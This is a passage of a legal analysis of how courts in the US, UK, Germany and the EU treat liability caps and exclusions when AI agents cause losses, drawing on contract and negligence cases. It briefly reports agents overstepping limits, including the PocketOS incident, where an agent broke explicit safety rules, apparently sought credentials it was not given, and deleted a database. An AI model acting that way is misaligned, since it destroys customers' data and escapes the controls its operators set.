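Courts generally look for both an unfair process, such as hidden terms or no real chance to negotiate, and an unfair result. In California, a very unfair process can make up for a less unfair result, and vice versa.

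Businesses rarely win on this ground, but a farming company did in *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982). The company was new to growing tomatoes and bought a machine for about $32,000 to sort them by weight. The machine was too slow and the crop piled up. The seller's printed form disclaimed all warranties and excluded consequential damages. A California appeal court refused to enforce either term and upheld damages of about $255,000. The buyer had no real bargaining power, nobody had pointed out the terms, and the seller knew far more about what the machine could do. The court also thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to buy a mass-produced machine without any enforceable standard of performance.

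A small business could make much the same argument about an agent sold "as is". It clicked to accept terms it couldn't change, and it couldn't reproduce the vendor's test results. But vendors now print these terms in capitals and warn users that agents make mistakes, which makes surprise harder to prove. Courts also judge unconscionability as of the signing, so a later $4 million loss doesn't make a $120,000 cap unconscionable. A company with its own lawyers would probably lose with this argument.

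### Gross negligence in New York

New York courts will not enforce a clause that protects a party from its own gross negligence. The leading case is *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992). A company monitored fire alarms for a Manhattan skyscraper under a contract that excluded its liability and, if the exclusion failed, capped damages at a nominal sum. Its dispatcher misunderstood a call from the building, thought the alarm system was out of service, and ignored the signals when a fire broke out. New York's highest court held that a jury could find this grossly negligent, in which case neither clause would protect the company.

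*Sommer* defined gross negligence as conduct that shows "reckless disregard for the rights of others" or "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing, which makes it different in kind from ordinary carelessness. Two later cases illustrate how courts apply this definition. In *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), thieves entered an art gallery through a skylight that an alarm company had left unwired. The court held that leaving it unwired was not gross negligence and enforced the clause. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), burglars broke into a bank vault. The court held that the bank had sufficiently alleged gross negligence by claiming that its security companies had known for weeks, if not months, that their equipment was malfunctioning, but had neither investigated nor told the bank.

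In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation* (2020), a dispute over mortgage-backed securities, the same court held that in a breach of contract case, gross negligence defeats only clauses that remove liability altogether or limit damages to a nominal sum. A cap of twelve months' fees that comes to $120,000 is probably not nominal, though a $100 cap would be much easier to attack. So a New York customer with the larger cap who sues for breach of contract might prove that the vendor was reckless and still recover no more than the cap, unless the contract had its own exception for gross negligence. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has one and Anthropic's business terms don't. That difference would matter if a court or arbitrator applied New York law.

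### Willful injury in California

California Civil Code section 1668 invalidates contracts that exempt a person from responsibility for fraud, "willful injury to the person or property of another", or violations of law. It was long unclear whether a clause could limit damages for such conduct without eliminating liability entirely.

In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 invalidates limits on damages for willful injury as well as complete exemptions. VanLaw manufactured a barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods sold to the supermarket chain Trader Joe's. New England alleged that VanLaw had offered to make a copy of the sauce for the chain directly, and that New England had lost the chain's business as a result. New England sued for lost profits, which the contract excluded.

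But the court also held that parties can limit their liability for a pure breach of contract. Section 1668 applies only if the defendant also violated a duty that exists independently of the contract, such as the duty not to defraud people or damage their property. Suppose a vendor promised that its agent would ask before deleting files, then removed the approval step to make the agent faster. Breaking that promise on purpose would not be enough to remove the cap. The customer would have to show that the vendor also committed an intentional tort, which normally means that someone at the company wanted the damage or knew it was practically certain.

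Showing that the agent "chose" to delete the database would not help the customer, because the vendor itself would need to have caused the injury willfully.

California has a separate rule for gross negligence. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The state's Supreme Court refused to apply the release to gross negligence, which it described as a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. Because that case involved a death and a complete release, it is less certain that the rule covers a cap on liability for a company's financial losses. However, the reasoning in *New England Country Foods* helps a customer argue that limiting liability can be as objectionable as excluding it.

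The table shows how these rules apply to the earlier worked example if the customer has proved its claim. In that example, the agent causes $4 million of damage, including $300,000 of direct loss, and the contract caps recovery at $120,000.

| What the customer establishes | Terms that fall | Most it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| A repair remedy failed of its essential purpose | The repair remedy only | $120,000 |
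| The cap was unconscionable | The cap | $300,000 |
| The cap and the exclusion were both unconscionable | Both | $4 million |
| Gross negligence, in a New York contract claim | Probably neither | $120,000 |
| Gross negligence in California, if the rule covers caps and exclusions | Both | $4 million |
| Willful injury in California | Both | $4 million |

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest large software case is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike, which does not involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the core of a computer's operating system. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge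 dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. American and United were almost back to normal within three days.

KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta puts the cost of the outage at $550 million in lost revenue and added expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. Delta's June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike capped liability and excluded consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any award to be in the "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of the claimed loss.

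Delta Air Lines (2024) alleges in its complaint, filed in a Georgia court, that CrowdStrike did not test the update, did not release it in stages, and had no means of rolling it back. Delta argues that if CrowdStrike had tried the update on even one computer, that computer would have crashed. Delta also alleges that it had not enabled automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway, in breach of a promise not to put any unauthorized "back door" into Delta's systems. Delta describes even the breach of contract as intentional or "no less than grossly negligent", presumably to avoid the cap.

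CrowdStrike filed its own federal suit, seeking a ruling that it owed only what the contract provided, according to ASIS International. In December 2024 it asked the Georgia court to dismiss Delta's case, citing the contractual limits and Georgia's economic loss rule, which stops a customer from turning a breach of contract into a tort claim when its loss is purely financial.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed because of Delta's allegation about the single test computer and because CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". She stressed that she was applying the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Delta must still prove them,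 and Georgia law defines gross negligence as a lack of even slight care.

She also let Delta sue for computer trespass. CrowdStrike argued that the contract authorized it to update Delta's systems, but the judge found that Delta had adequately alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly accessed them without permission. This claim could be valuable because Delta seeks lost profits under Georgia's computer trespass statute, which the contract would otherwise exclude.

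Accounts differ on which of Delta's other claims survived. Transportation Today reports that the judge dismissed all the fraud claims, but the passage it quotes covers only statements made before the contract's date of June 30, 2022. ch-aviation reports that everything went ahead except two claims that Delta had withdrawn. A narrower fraud claim probably remains. The judge rejected Delta's general challenge to the economic loss rule, observing that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have written the rule out of their contract.

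The ruling did not decide whether the cap applies. Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta could recover far more than the cap if it proves gross negligence. If it proves only an ordinary breach, CrowdStrike's figure may be about right.

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no trial and no ruling on the cap. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the parties had until fall 2026 to finish exchanging evidence and that Delta was the only customer to have sued for damages. In its financial report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike states that the exchange of evidence is continuing and that it can't estimate its possible losses. It also reports $18.1 million in expenses that quarter, after insurance, for the incident and related matters, including other lawsuits and government inquiries. That quarterly total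 is more than CrowdStrike's lawyer thinks the company could owe Delta.

CrowdStrike also reports that it has offered settlements to some customers. It describes the total as immaterial and expects its insurers to cover all of it.

### When would an agent vendor be grossly negligent?

Delta's best fact was that the CrowdStrike update crashed computers predictably, so one test would have revealed the fault. Most agent cases have no exact equivalent. An agent that deletes the wrong files in one run out of 250 could pass a hundred tests and still do so for a customer the next day, so the customer would need evidence of what the vendor knew about the problem and how it responded.

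A known failure rate helps to show that a vendor was reckless, but it probably isn't enough on its own. If a vendor's tests show unapproved deletions in 0.4% of runs, and customers run the agent 500,000 times a month, the vendor should expect about 2,000 such deletions monthly. Releasing the agent anyway could look reckless. But all complex software has known faults, and the vendor would have a reasonable defense if it had published the figure and suggested precautions. Its position would be much weaker if it had told customers nothing.

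Ignored incident reports are stronger evidence, because they resemble the allegations in *Abacus*. If ten customers had reported that the agent deleted backups, and the vendor had closed the reports without investigating, it could hardly claim that an eleventh deletion was a surprise. A vendor that was working on a fix, or had warned its other customers, looks careless at worst. To prove any of this, the customer would need the vendor's internal records, which may be hard to get.

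The lack of a confirmation step before destructive actions matters because the step is easy to add and well known. A vendor that left it out would have trouble explaining why, especially if its engineers had asked for one. Many agents ask for confirmation by default but let the customer turn it off. A vendor whose customer had turned it off would be in a far better position, unless the agent had bypassed a restriction that was still in place. Delta's complaints about staged releases and rollback also apply to agents. If a vendor released a new model to every customer at once, with no way to return to the old one, a court might regard that as an extreme departure from ordinary practice.

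The customer may also have been careless, for example by giving the agent administrator access when read-only access would have been enough, or by keeping backups where the agent could delete them. This doesn't show that the vendor was careful, so it doesn't fully rebut a claim of gross negligence. But it can reduce the damages, because a court may divide responsibility in a negligence case and may refuse to award losses that the customer could reasonably have avoided. In Georgia, a negligence claimant who is 50% or more responsible recovers nothing. CrowdStrike's argument that Delta "vastly underinvested" in its infrastructure, which Delta denies, could therefore matter as much as the argument over the cap.

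The facts can favor both sides, as in the PocketOS incident. The agent broke explicit safety rules, which helps PocketOS, the customer, but Cursor, the vendor, could argue that it controlled neither the token's broad access nor the cloud provider's interface. PocketOS would have a stronger case if it could show that Cursor already knew its agent searched for credentials it had not been given.

A trespass claim like Delta's would be harder to bring over an agent, because the customer usually gives the agent access and the vendor doesn't know what the agent will do. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike knowingly installed an update on systems set to refuse it. An agent vendor would be in a similar position to CrowdStrike's if it deliberately overrode a setting that kept its agent out of a production system.

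Even a good case may not be worth bringing. Lawyers told TechTarget that proving gross negligence can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. In the worked example, removing the cap but not the exclusion of consequential loss would increase the customer's recovery by $180,000. Delta can justify the expense because it is claiming $500 million.

### Why arbitration leaves few precedents

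The public can read Judge Ellerbe's ruling because Delta's contract sent disputes to the state courts of Fulton County, Georgia. If a customer on OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard business terms alleged gross negligence, the claim would go to private arbitration instead. The decision would bind only the two parties, and later arbitrators might never see it and would not have to follow it.

An appeal usually wouldn't bring the question before a court either. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. An arbitrator could decide that twelve months' fees are a "nominal" sum, or that a missing confirmation step is gross negligence, and no court would review the reasoning. This can hurt vendors as well as customers, since a vendor ordered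 to pay a very large award has almost no way to challenge it.

Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in the terms of 51% of the 86 generative AI tools they studied, and class-action waivers in 47%. Both are less common than in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries, which found them in about two-thirds of contracts. They still warn that terms that restrict access to the courts could slow the development of the law just as AI is raising new questions. Lawsuits over the tools without arbitration clauses could produce public rulings, but a customer who can recover only a few hundred dollars is unlikely to pay for one.

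Precedents are more likely to come from suits by people who never agreed to arbitrate, such as injured outsiders and state attorneys general. But an attorney general's suit may never test the cap, because the cap governs what the vendor owes its customer. A ruling on the cap is most likely to come from a suit by a customer like Delta, with a very large loss and enough bargaining power to keep its disputes in court.

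## What limits do British and EU rules place on these clauses?

A British business that accepts a vendor's standard terms is better protected than an American one, because the vendor may have to prove that its liability cap is reasonable. German courts are stricter, and consumers in the UK and the EU can disregard many of the terms that AI vendors use. But the clause that chooses which country's law governs the contract can remove most of this protection for a business.

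### The British reasonableness test

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 limits how far a business can exclude or restrict its liability. Under section 2, a business can never exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can limit liability for other negligent damage only if the term is reasonable. Section 3 applies the same test to any breach of contract, but only if the customer deals on the vendor's "written standard terms of business". Scotland has a separate version with a similar test.

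Negligence under section 2 includes breaking a contractual promise to take reasonable care. A customer with a fully negotiated contract can therefore still challenge the cap if it complains that the vendor tested the agent carelessly.

A term is reasonable if it was fair to include it, given what the parties knew or should have known when they signed. As with unconscionability in American law, courts do not judge the term by the size of the eventual loss, but a vendor whose agents work on live databases should know that very large losses are possible. When a term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court must also consider the vendor's resources and how far it could have insured itself. A large model developer would find it hard to argue that it lacked the resources to accept a higher cap. If the cap is unreasonable, courts do not replace it with a higher one.

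An "as is" clause is harder to classify, because it prevents a promise from arising instead of limiting liability for breaking one. Section 13 stops a vendor from using such a clause to avoid the duty of care under section 2. For other promises, the customer could rely on the part of section 3 on performance "substantially different" from what the customer reasonably expected. The vendor would reply that a customer who had read "as is" could not reasonably have expected much.

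The exception for contracts that create or transfer intellectual property rights probably doesn't protect a cap on liability for a deleted database. Vendors might also invoke this exception, since a software contract usually includes a license, but it applies only "so far as" the contract relates to those rights.

### Why one software cap failed and another survived

In the late 1980s St Albans council bought software from the computer company ICL to administer a local tax. The software overstated the number of taxpayers by 2,966, so the council set the tax too low and paid too much to the county. ICL's terms capped its liability at £100,000, but the trial judge refused to apply the cap and awarded £1,314,846. The Court of Appeal upheld that refusal in *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), but took £484,000 and some interest off the award because the council had collected that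 money from taxpayers the following year.

According to White (1997), in *Caveat Vendor?*, the trial judge gave four deciding reasons: the parties had unequal bargaining power, ICL had not justified the £100,000 figure, ICL was insured (for £50 million worldwide), and ICL could bear the loss better than a local authority. White thinks the judge was too generous to the council, which had professional advisers and had left the purchase late.

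By contrast, the Court of Appeal upheld the supplier's clauses in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), reversing the trial judge's finding that they were unreasonable. Watford, a mail-order computer seller, paid just over £100,000 for a business system that had serious problems from the start. It claimed about £5.5 million, mostly for lost profits. The contract excluded indirect loss and capped liability for other losses at the price of the system. Pinsent Masons explains that the court thought experienced businesspeople of equal bargaining strength were the best judges of whether their terms were fair. Watford had negotiated a lower price and a promise that Sanderson would use its best endeavours to minimize losses. It also used a similar exclusion in its own sales contracts.

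Bargaining mattered more in these cases than the size of the loss relative to the cap, which cannot explain the results. The council's loss was about 13 times the cap, while Watford's claim was roughly 40 times the combined limits in its contracts. A small retailer that clicked to accept an agent vendor's terms resembles the council more than Watford, while the reverse is true of a bank with a procurement department.

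Under these decisions, a cap of twelve months' fees could also be challenged. White argues that linking a cap to the contract price is no better than picking an arbitrary figure, since the price is a poor guide to how much damage software can do. The court in *Watford* accepted a cap equal to the price, but it treated the lost profits as indirect. Pinsent Masons doubts that they were, and suggests that the cap would have been harder to defend if it alone had stopped Watford from recovering £4.4 million of direct loss.

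### What recent cases add

Bristows' *Breach without compensation* describes a recent county court case, *Lumley Baxter v. Aviva*. Aviva ran an online platform for financial advisers, and a 2017 upgrade caused problems that took many months to fix. The contract contained no promise about quality, but the court implied a term that the platform would be reasonably fit for its purpose. It also rejected Aviva's exclusions, because Aviva had more bargaining power and complete control of the platform, and because the exclusions were badly labelled and wide enough to cover deliberate harm.

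Lumley Baxter, a firm with three partners, claimed about £1.2 million and received £1. The court accepted that staff had wasted around 456 hours, but the firm paid no overtime, earned 70% of its revenue from fixed annual fees and couldn't prove it had lost any business. A county court ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a customer would have the same problem of proof after an agent's mistake. A customer whose staff spend weeks repairing the damage should record their hours, any overtime and each lost sale.

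A customer that negotiates can lose the protection of section 3. CMS's *Clear exclusion of liability leads to reverse summary judgment* (2023) reports that a Hong Kong company claimed about $312.7 million from Pinewood, which supplied it with software for car dealers. The contract excluded liability for lost profits and wasted expenditure. The company argued that the exclusion was one of Pinewood's standard terms. The High Court (2023) gave judgment for Pinewood without a trial, because the parties had amended other terms and so had not dealt on Pinewood's standard ones.

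Pinsent Masons noted after *Watford* that some customers had become reluctant to negotiate for this reason. They don't need to avoid negotiating altogether. The council in *St Albans* had asked for changes, and section 3 still applied because ICL's terms stayed effectively unchanged. The risk arises when the vendor changes some of its legal terms but keeps a cap the customer can't accept.

Where the test does apply to a negotiated contract, the vendor will often pass it. Bristows' *The bespoke bargain bites back* covers *Trinsic Collagen v. Procoll* (2026), a dispute about a drinks ingredient. The supplier was the world's only source of its product, but the High Court still upheld the cap and the exclusion of lost profits because both sides had lawyers and the buyer had won other concessions. A bank would therefore struggle to defeat a negotiated cap by showing that only one vendor had a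 suitable agent.

### How a choice of law can remove the test

Under section 27 of the 1977 Act, the Act's main controls do not apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it and a foreign country's law would otherwise have applied. If the parties make no choice, a service contract normally falls under the law of the place where the provider has its central administration, which is California for a vendor run from San Francisco. A British retailer could therefore persuade such a vendor to accept English law and still have no right to a reasonable cap on liability.

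Solicitors Journal's *Convrgnt v Kennedys Dubai* reports a 2026 case in which a Dubai construction company alleged that its law firm had failed to recover more than £15.8 million for it. The firm's terms chose English law and capped its liability at £3 million. The usual rule pointed to the UK, where the firm had its central administration, but the High Court found that the work was manifestly more closely connected with Dubai. Section 27 therefore applied and the cap stood.

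The judge added that she would otherwise have found the £3 million cap unreasonable. The firm had about £30 million of insurance, and the partner in charge could not explain the figure. An agent vendor that copied its cap from an old software contract might also be unable to explain the amount.

A British customer of a California vendor could try the *Convrgnt* argument in reverse and claim that its contract is manifestly more closely connected with England. This is hard to prove, especially if the vendor builds, runs and supports the agent from the United States.

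If the contract chooses California law, the British customer is usually in a worse position still. The 1977 Act overrides a foreign choice of law only if the vendor imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade the Act. A California company that uses its home law for customers everywhere can easily argue that it had another reason. The choice would be less effective if the vendor, the customer and the work were all in Britain, because Britain's mandatory rules would then still apply. Otherwise, the customer has to rely on California's narrower exceptions for willful injury, unconscionable terms and perhaps gross negligence.

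Anthropic's business terms send disputes with British customers to an arbitrator in Dublin. The location doesn't determine which law applies, but Irish law would give customers little help because it has no general reasonableness test for liability clauses in service contracts between businesses. If English law applies, including its controls on liability clauses, the arbitrator has to use the same reasonableness test as a court.

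### German law on standard terms

Germany reviews standard terms between businesses more strictly than any other large European economy. Three sections of its Civil Code matter most here:

- Section 276 prevents anyone from excluding liability in advance for their own intentional acts, even in a negotiated contract.
- Section 309 prohibits standard terms that exclude or limit liability for gross negligence. It applies directly only to consumer contracts.
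- Section 307 invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, contrary to good faith. It covers businesses too, and the Federal Court of Justice relied on it in 2007 to extend the rule on gross negligence to them.

Section 307 also restricts how far a vendor can limit its liability for ordinary carelessness. German lawyers call a duty on which the whole purpose of the contract depends a cardinal duty. If a vendor breaches one, its standard terms cannot limit damages to less than the typical, foreseeable loss for that kind of contract, so a fixed cap must cover that loss. Keeping a customer's data intact is probably a cardinal duty for a vendor that sells an agent to manage databases. The cost of restoring a database is a typical loss when such an agent fails, so a $120,000 cap would look too low if restoration typically costs $300,000.

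A German court strikes out an excessive clause entirely rather than trimming it to the widest version the law allows. The Code's ordinary rules then apply, which allow damages for lost profits and set no cap. A vendor whose cap makes no exception for gross negligence can therefore lose the cap even when it was only slightly careless. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" generally doesn't save the clause. Once the customer has shown a breach, the vendor must also prove that it was not at fault, but the court can reduce the damages if the customer was careless too.

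Vendors can escape these rules by negotiating the clause, but German courts require proof that the vendor was seriously willing to change it. Choosing a foreign law is much easier, because German courts generally accept that choice in contracts between businesses when the vendor is abroad. The parties in Germany's governing coalition agreed in 2025 to relax the rules for contracts between large companies.

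### Article 13 of the Data Act

Under Article 13 of the EU's Data Act, which applies in every member state, an unfair term about data does not bind a business if another business imposed it unilaterally. Hannes Snellman's *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises* notes that Article 13 covers contracts signed after September 12, 2025, with separate rules for older ones.

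*Unfair contractual terms*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists terms that exclude or limit liability for intentional acts or gross negligence among those that are always unfair. Other terms are presumed unfair unless the vendor shows otherwise, such as those that inappropriately limit the customer's remedies when the vendor doesn't perform. A cap of twelve months' fees could fall into either group, depending on how careless the vendor was.

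A term counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and could not influence it. The vendor has to prove that it did not impose the term, but a customer that clicked "accept" without objecting has a weak case. Before signing, the customer should at least email the vendor to ask for a higher cap, and keep the refusal.

How much agent damage the article covers is less certain. It applies to liability for breach of "data related obligations", and Maples Group's *The EU Data Act's Unfair Terms Rules* explains that it covers a general liability clause only to the extent that the clause relates to those obligations. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, the vendor has probably broken a promise to keep the data confidential, and the article should apply. If an agent deletes a database, the article can apply only if the vendor promised to preserve data or to ask before deleting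 it, and many contracts contain no such promise. The vendor could also argue that the Data Act is about sharing data, not about software that destroys it.

The article almost certainly does not cover refunds that an agent issued by mistake, because the loss is money. The same cap could therefore be void for the retailer's deleted order history but valid for its mistaken refunds.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Data Act in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposals mainly concern trade secrets, government access to data and switching between cloud providers, and would leave the test in Article 13 largely unchanged.

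### What consumers can ignore

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 replaces the 1977 Act for consumer contracts. A term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. Vendors also cannot exclude certain basic promises, such as the promise to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. What a vendor tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. An assurance that the agent asks before deleting files could therefore bind the vendor, even if a merger clause would keep the same assurance out of a business contract.

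Section 46 of the Act closely fits cases where an agent causes damage. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. The consumer still has to show that the vendor was careless, and a vendor might argue that a hosted agent is a service rather than digital content.

Two gambling cases suggest how British courts would treat exclusions for software faults. Bird & Bird's *Limiting liability in Consumer Terms* reports that Betfred had to pay a customer £1.7 million in winnings, although it blamed a software defect and its terms excluded liability for defects. In a later case against Paddy Power, the terms excluded liability for a "systems or communications error". RPC's *Excluding liability for online game errors* says the court held that this did not cover a human mistake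 in programming the game. Hill Dickinson's *Exclusion of liability* adds that the judge considered the exclusions unfair even if they had covered the mistake. Both customers claimed a prize that the game had shown them, which is easier to value than a lost photo collection.

EU consumers have similar protection under the Unfair Terms Directive of 1993. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 adds quality rules for digital services, including many that consumers get in exchange for personal data. The service must match its description and perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, given the vendor's public statements. If it doesn't, the consumer can have it put right, pay less or end the contract. But the directive leaves damages to national law, so it doesn't itself compensate anyone for deleted files. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may provide that compensation.

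Several common AI terms would probably fail under these rules:

- "As is" clauses. Under the Digital Content Directive, a vendor can fall below the normal standard only if it points out the specific shortcoming and the consumer separately accepts it. A box that accepts all the terms at once is not enough.
- Exclusions of every kind of damages, like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms.
- Clauses that make the user responsible for everything the agent does, at least when it disobeyed the user.
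- Indemnities that require a consumer to cover the vendor's losses even if the consumer did nothing wrong.
- Unlimited rights to change the service. The directive requires a valid reason stated in the contract, and lets the consumer leave if the change does more than minor harm.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), the Trinity College study of six AI services, similarly concludes that the terms are potentially unfair and that regulators have grounds to investigate. A clear and prominent warning that an agent can delete files is more likely to be upheld, because it helps define what the consumer is buying.

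A clause choosing foreign law doesn't usually remove these rights. In the UK, section 74 of the 2015 Act preserves the rules on unfair terms if the contract has a close connection with the UK. EU consumers generally keep the mandatory protections of their home country's law when a vendor targets customers there.

### The same cap under each set of rules

The table uses the earlier example of a $4 million loss, $300,000 of it direct, under a contract that caps liability at $120,000 and excludes consequential loss. As before, the customer has proved a breach. The last row covers a consumer who pays $20 a month, so the same formula gives a cap of $240.

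| Customer and governing law | Would the cap survive? | Most the customer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Small British business on standard terms, with the 1977 Act in force | Doubtful; the vendor must justify it | $300,000, or $4 million if the exclusion also fails |
| Large British business that negotiated its terms, with the 1977 Act in force | Probably | $120,000 |
| British business and California vendor that chose English law | Almost certainly | $120,000 |
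| British business under California law | Yes, unless a California exception applies | $120,000 |
| Business on standard terms under German law | Probably not | $4 million, less a share for its own carelessness |
| EU business relying on Article 13 after the vendor refused to negotiate | Not for gross negligence over data; otherwise uncertain | Between $120,000 and $4 million |
| UK or EU consumer | Probably not | The loss the consumer can prove |

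A business with some bargaining power might therefore gain more by changing the governing law than by raising the cap. In this example, doubling the cap would add $120,000 to its recovery, while switching to German law could add several million. The vendor's lawyers will know this too, so they may well offer the higher cap first.

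## What can people who never signed the contract recover?

Because the vendor's liability cap binds only its customer, a third party can in principle recover all the losses an AI agent causes it. But third parties have much stronger claims for injuries and damaged property than for lost money. If the vendor has to pay, its contract may let it recover the full amount from its customer.

### Who owes a duty of care

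Most third parties would sue in negligence. The vendor's customer is usually the easiest party to sue, because it chose the agent, gave it access and could have supervised it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms treats some common failures as likely negligence. According to A&O Shearman, these include using a new system without checking that it suits the task, and failing to oversee what it produces. These examples concern professionals, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to a retailer. English courts will probably consult the statement, though it does not bind them.

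Whether a vendor owes a duty of care to people outside the contract depends on how specialized its product is. The taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. A vendor whose agent only pays invoices can similarly predict the agent's mistakes. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. The taskforce doesn't rule out liability for creating a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, but it expects such cases to be rare.

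A vendor that has sent out updates to reduce risks may also be more likely to owe a duty of care. A&O Shearman still thinks withholding updates is riskier for vendors, because it makes accidents more likely and could itself be careless if a court finds a duty anyway.

American scholars disagree about how far tort law should reach. According to Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), many regard AI as uniquely disruptive and so doubt that developers and users should be liable at all. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main claim against developers of general-purpose models, but mostly considers physical injury.

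Defendants will often argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, and cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) among other cases. In *Hughes*, workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps there. Similarly, a vendor needn't have foreseen the exact command that wiped a stranger's server, only that an agent with broad access might delete things. After the published incidents, few vendors could deny that this was foreseeable.

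The third party must also show that the defendant was careless. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard it should have met. A safety framework that a customer could not enforce as a promise may therefore still help a third party prove negligence.

### Proving that the carelessness caused the loss

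The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is hard for outsiders to prove because the vendor and the customer hold the agent's records. The taskforce suggests that English courts could draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep such records.

Rerunning the agent with the missing safeguard in place could also help show whether the safeguard would have prevented the loss. Suppose an agent without an approval step destroys a third party's files in 30 of 100 test runs. If it destroys them in none of 100 runs with the step, the third party has strong evidence that the step would have prevented the loss. If it still destroys them in 20, the step would have prevented only about a third of the deletions. That result would probably defeat the claim, because the third party normally has to show that the safeguard would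 more likely than not have prevented the loss.

Several companies' mistakes may combine to cause damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that when several parties were careless and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the damage, English law sometimes accepts proof that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage". The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. Many agent cases won't need this rule. At PocketOS, for example, either a narrower token or a confirmation step would probably have stopped the deletion, so each weakness meets the ordinary test for causation.

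Greater autonomy may make the developer a more obvious defendant but also make the case against it harder to prove. The taskforce thinks autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely, Pinsent Masons reports, presumably because the user has less control. But A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce also expects courts to have difficulty holding AI providers liable at high levels of autonomy unless the law develops. The Law Gazette likewise reports a risk of "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

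### When the only loss is money

Courts in England and the United States generally do not award damages in negligence for financial loss unless it results from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. They worry that one careless act could otherwise make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people.

In the English case of *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's workers cut a power cable, and a nearby factory had to stop work. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more batches it couldn't process during the power cut. If an agent disrupted a factory's control system, the owner could probably recover for a ruined batch but not for lost profit on batches the factory couldn't start.

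California applies a similar rule. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a gas leak sued over lost customers. The state's Supreme Court rejected their claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The car rental companies that used PocketOS would face the same objection if they sued Cursor, the vendor of the agent, over lost bookings. They would have a better claim against PocketOS under their contracts with it, though those contracts may also cap liability.

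There are exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let the operator of an airport restaurant sue for business it lost because a contractor took too long to renovate the restaurant, although the two had no contract with each other. The work was for that restaurant, so the contractor could easily foresee who would suffer from a delay. A supplier might use this argument if a vendor built an agent specifically to handle that supplier's orders. The argument would not help the many businesses that a general-purpose agent might affect.

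People can also recover financial losses from relying on a careless statement, as the passenger did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to attribute a chatbot's statements to the developer of the model or application. The more likely defendant is the business that presents the chatbot as speaking for it, so a shopper would normally sue the retailer.

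It is less clear whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A federal appeals court held in an insurance dispute, *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), that data was not tangible property. A defendant could cite that case to argue that a third party who lost a database lost only money. The third party would reply that the agent destroyed a valuable asset, which is much closer to property damage than to a missed sale.

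Public lawsuits don't fill this gap. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California, in its case over the Hugging Face break-in, is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant and the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly. Neither amount depends on the victims' losses.

### Is an agent a product?

Under product liability, an injured person can recover from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have traditionally applied product liability to tangible goods and negligence to services. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that software has features of both goods and services. They argue that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which would favor applying negligence.

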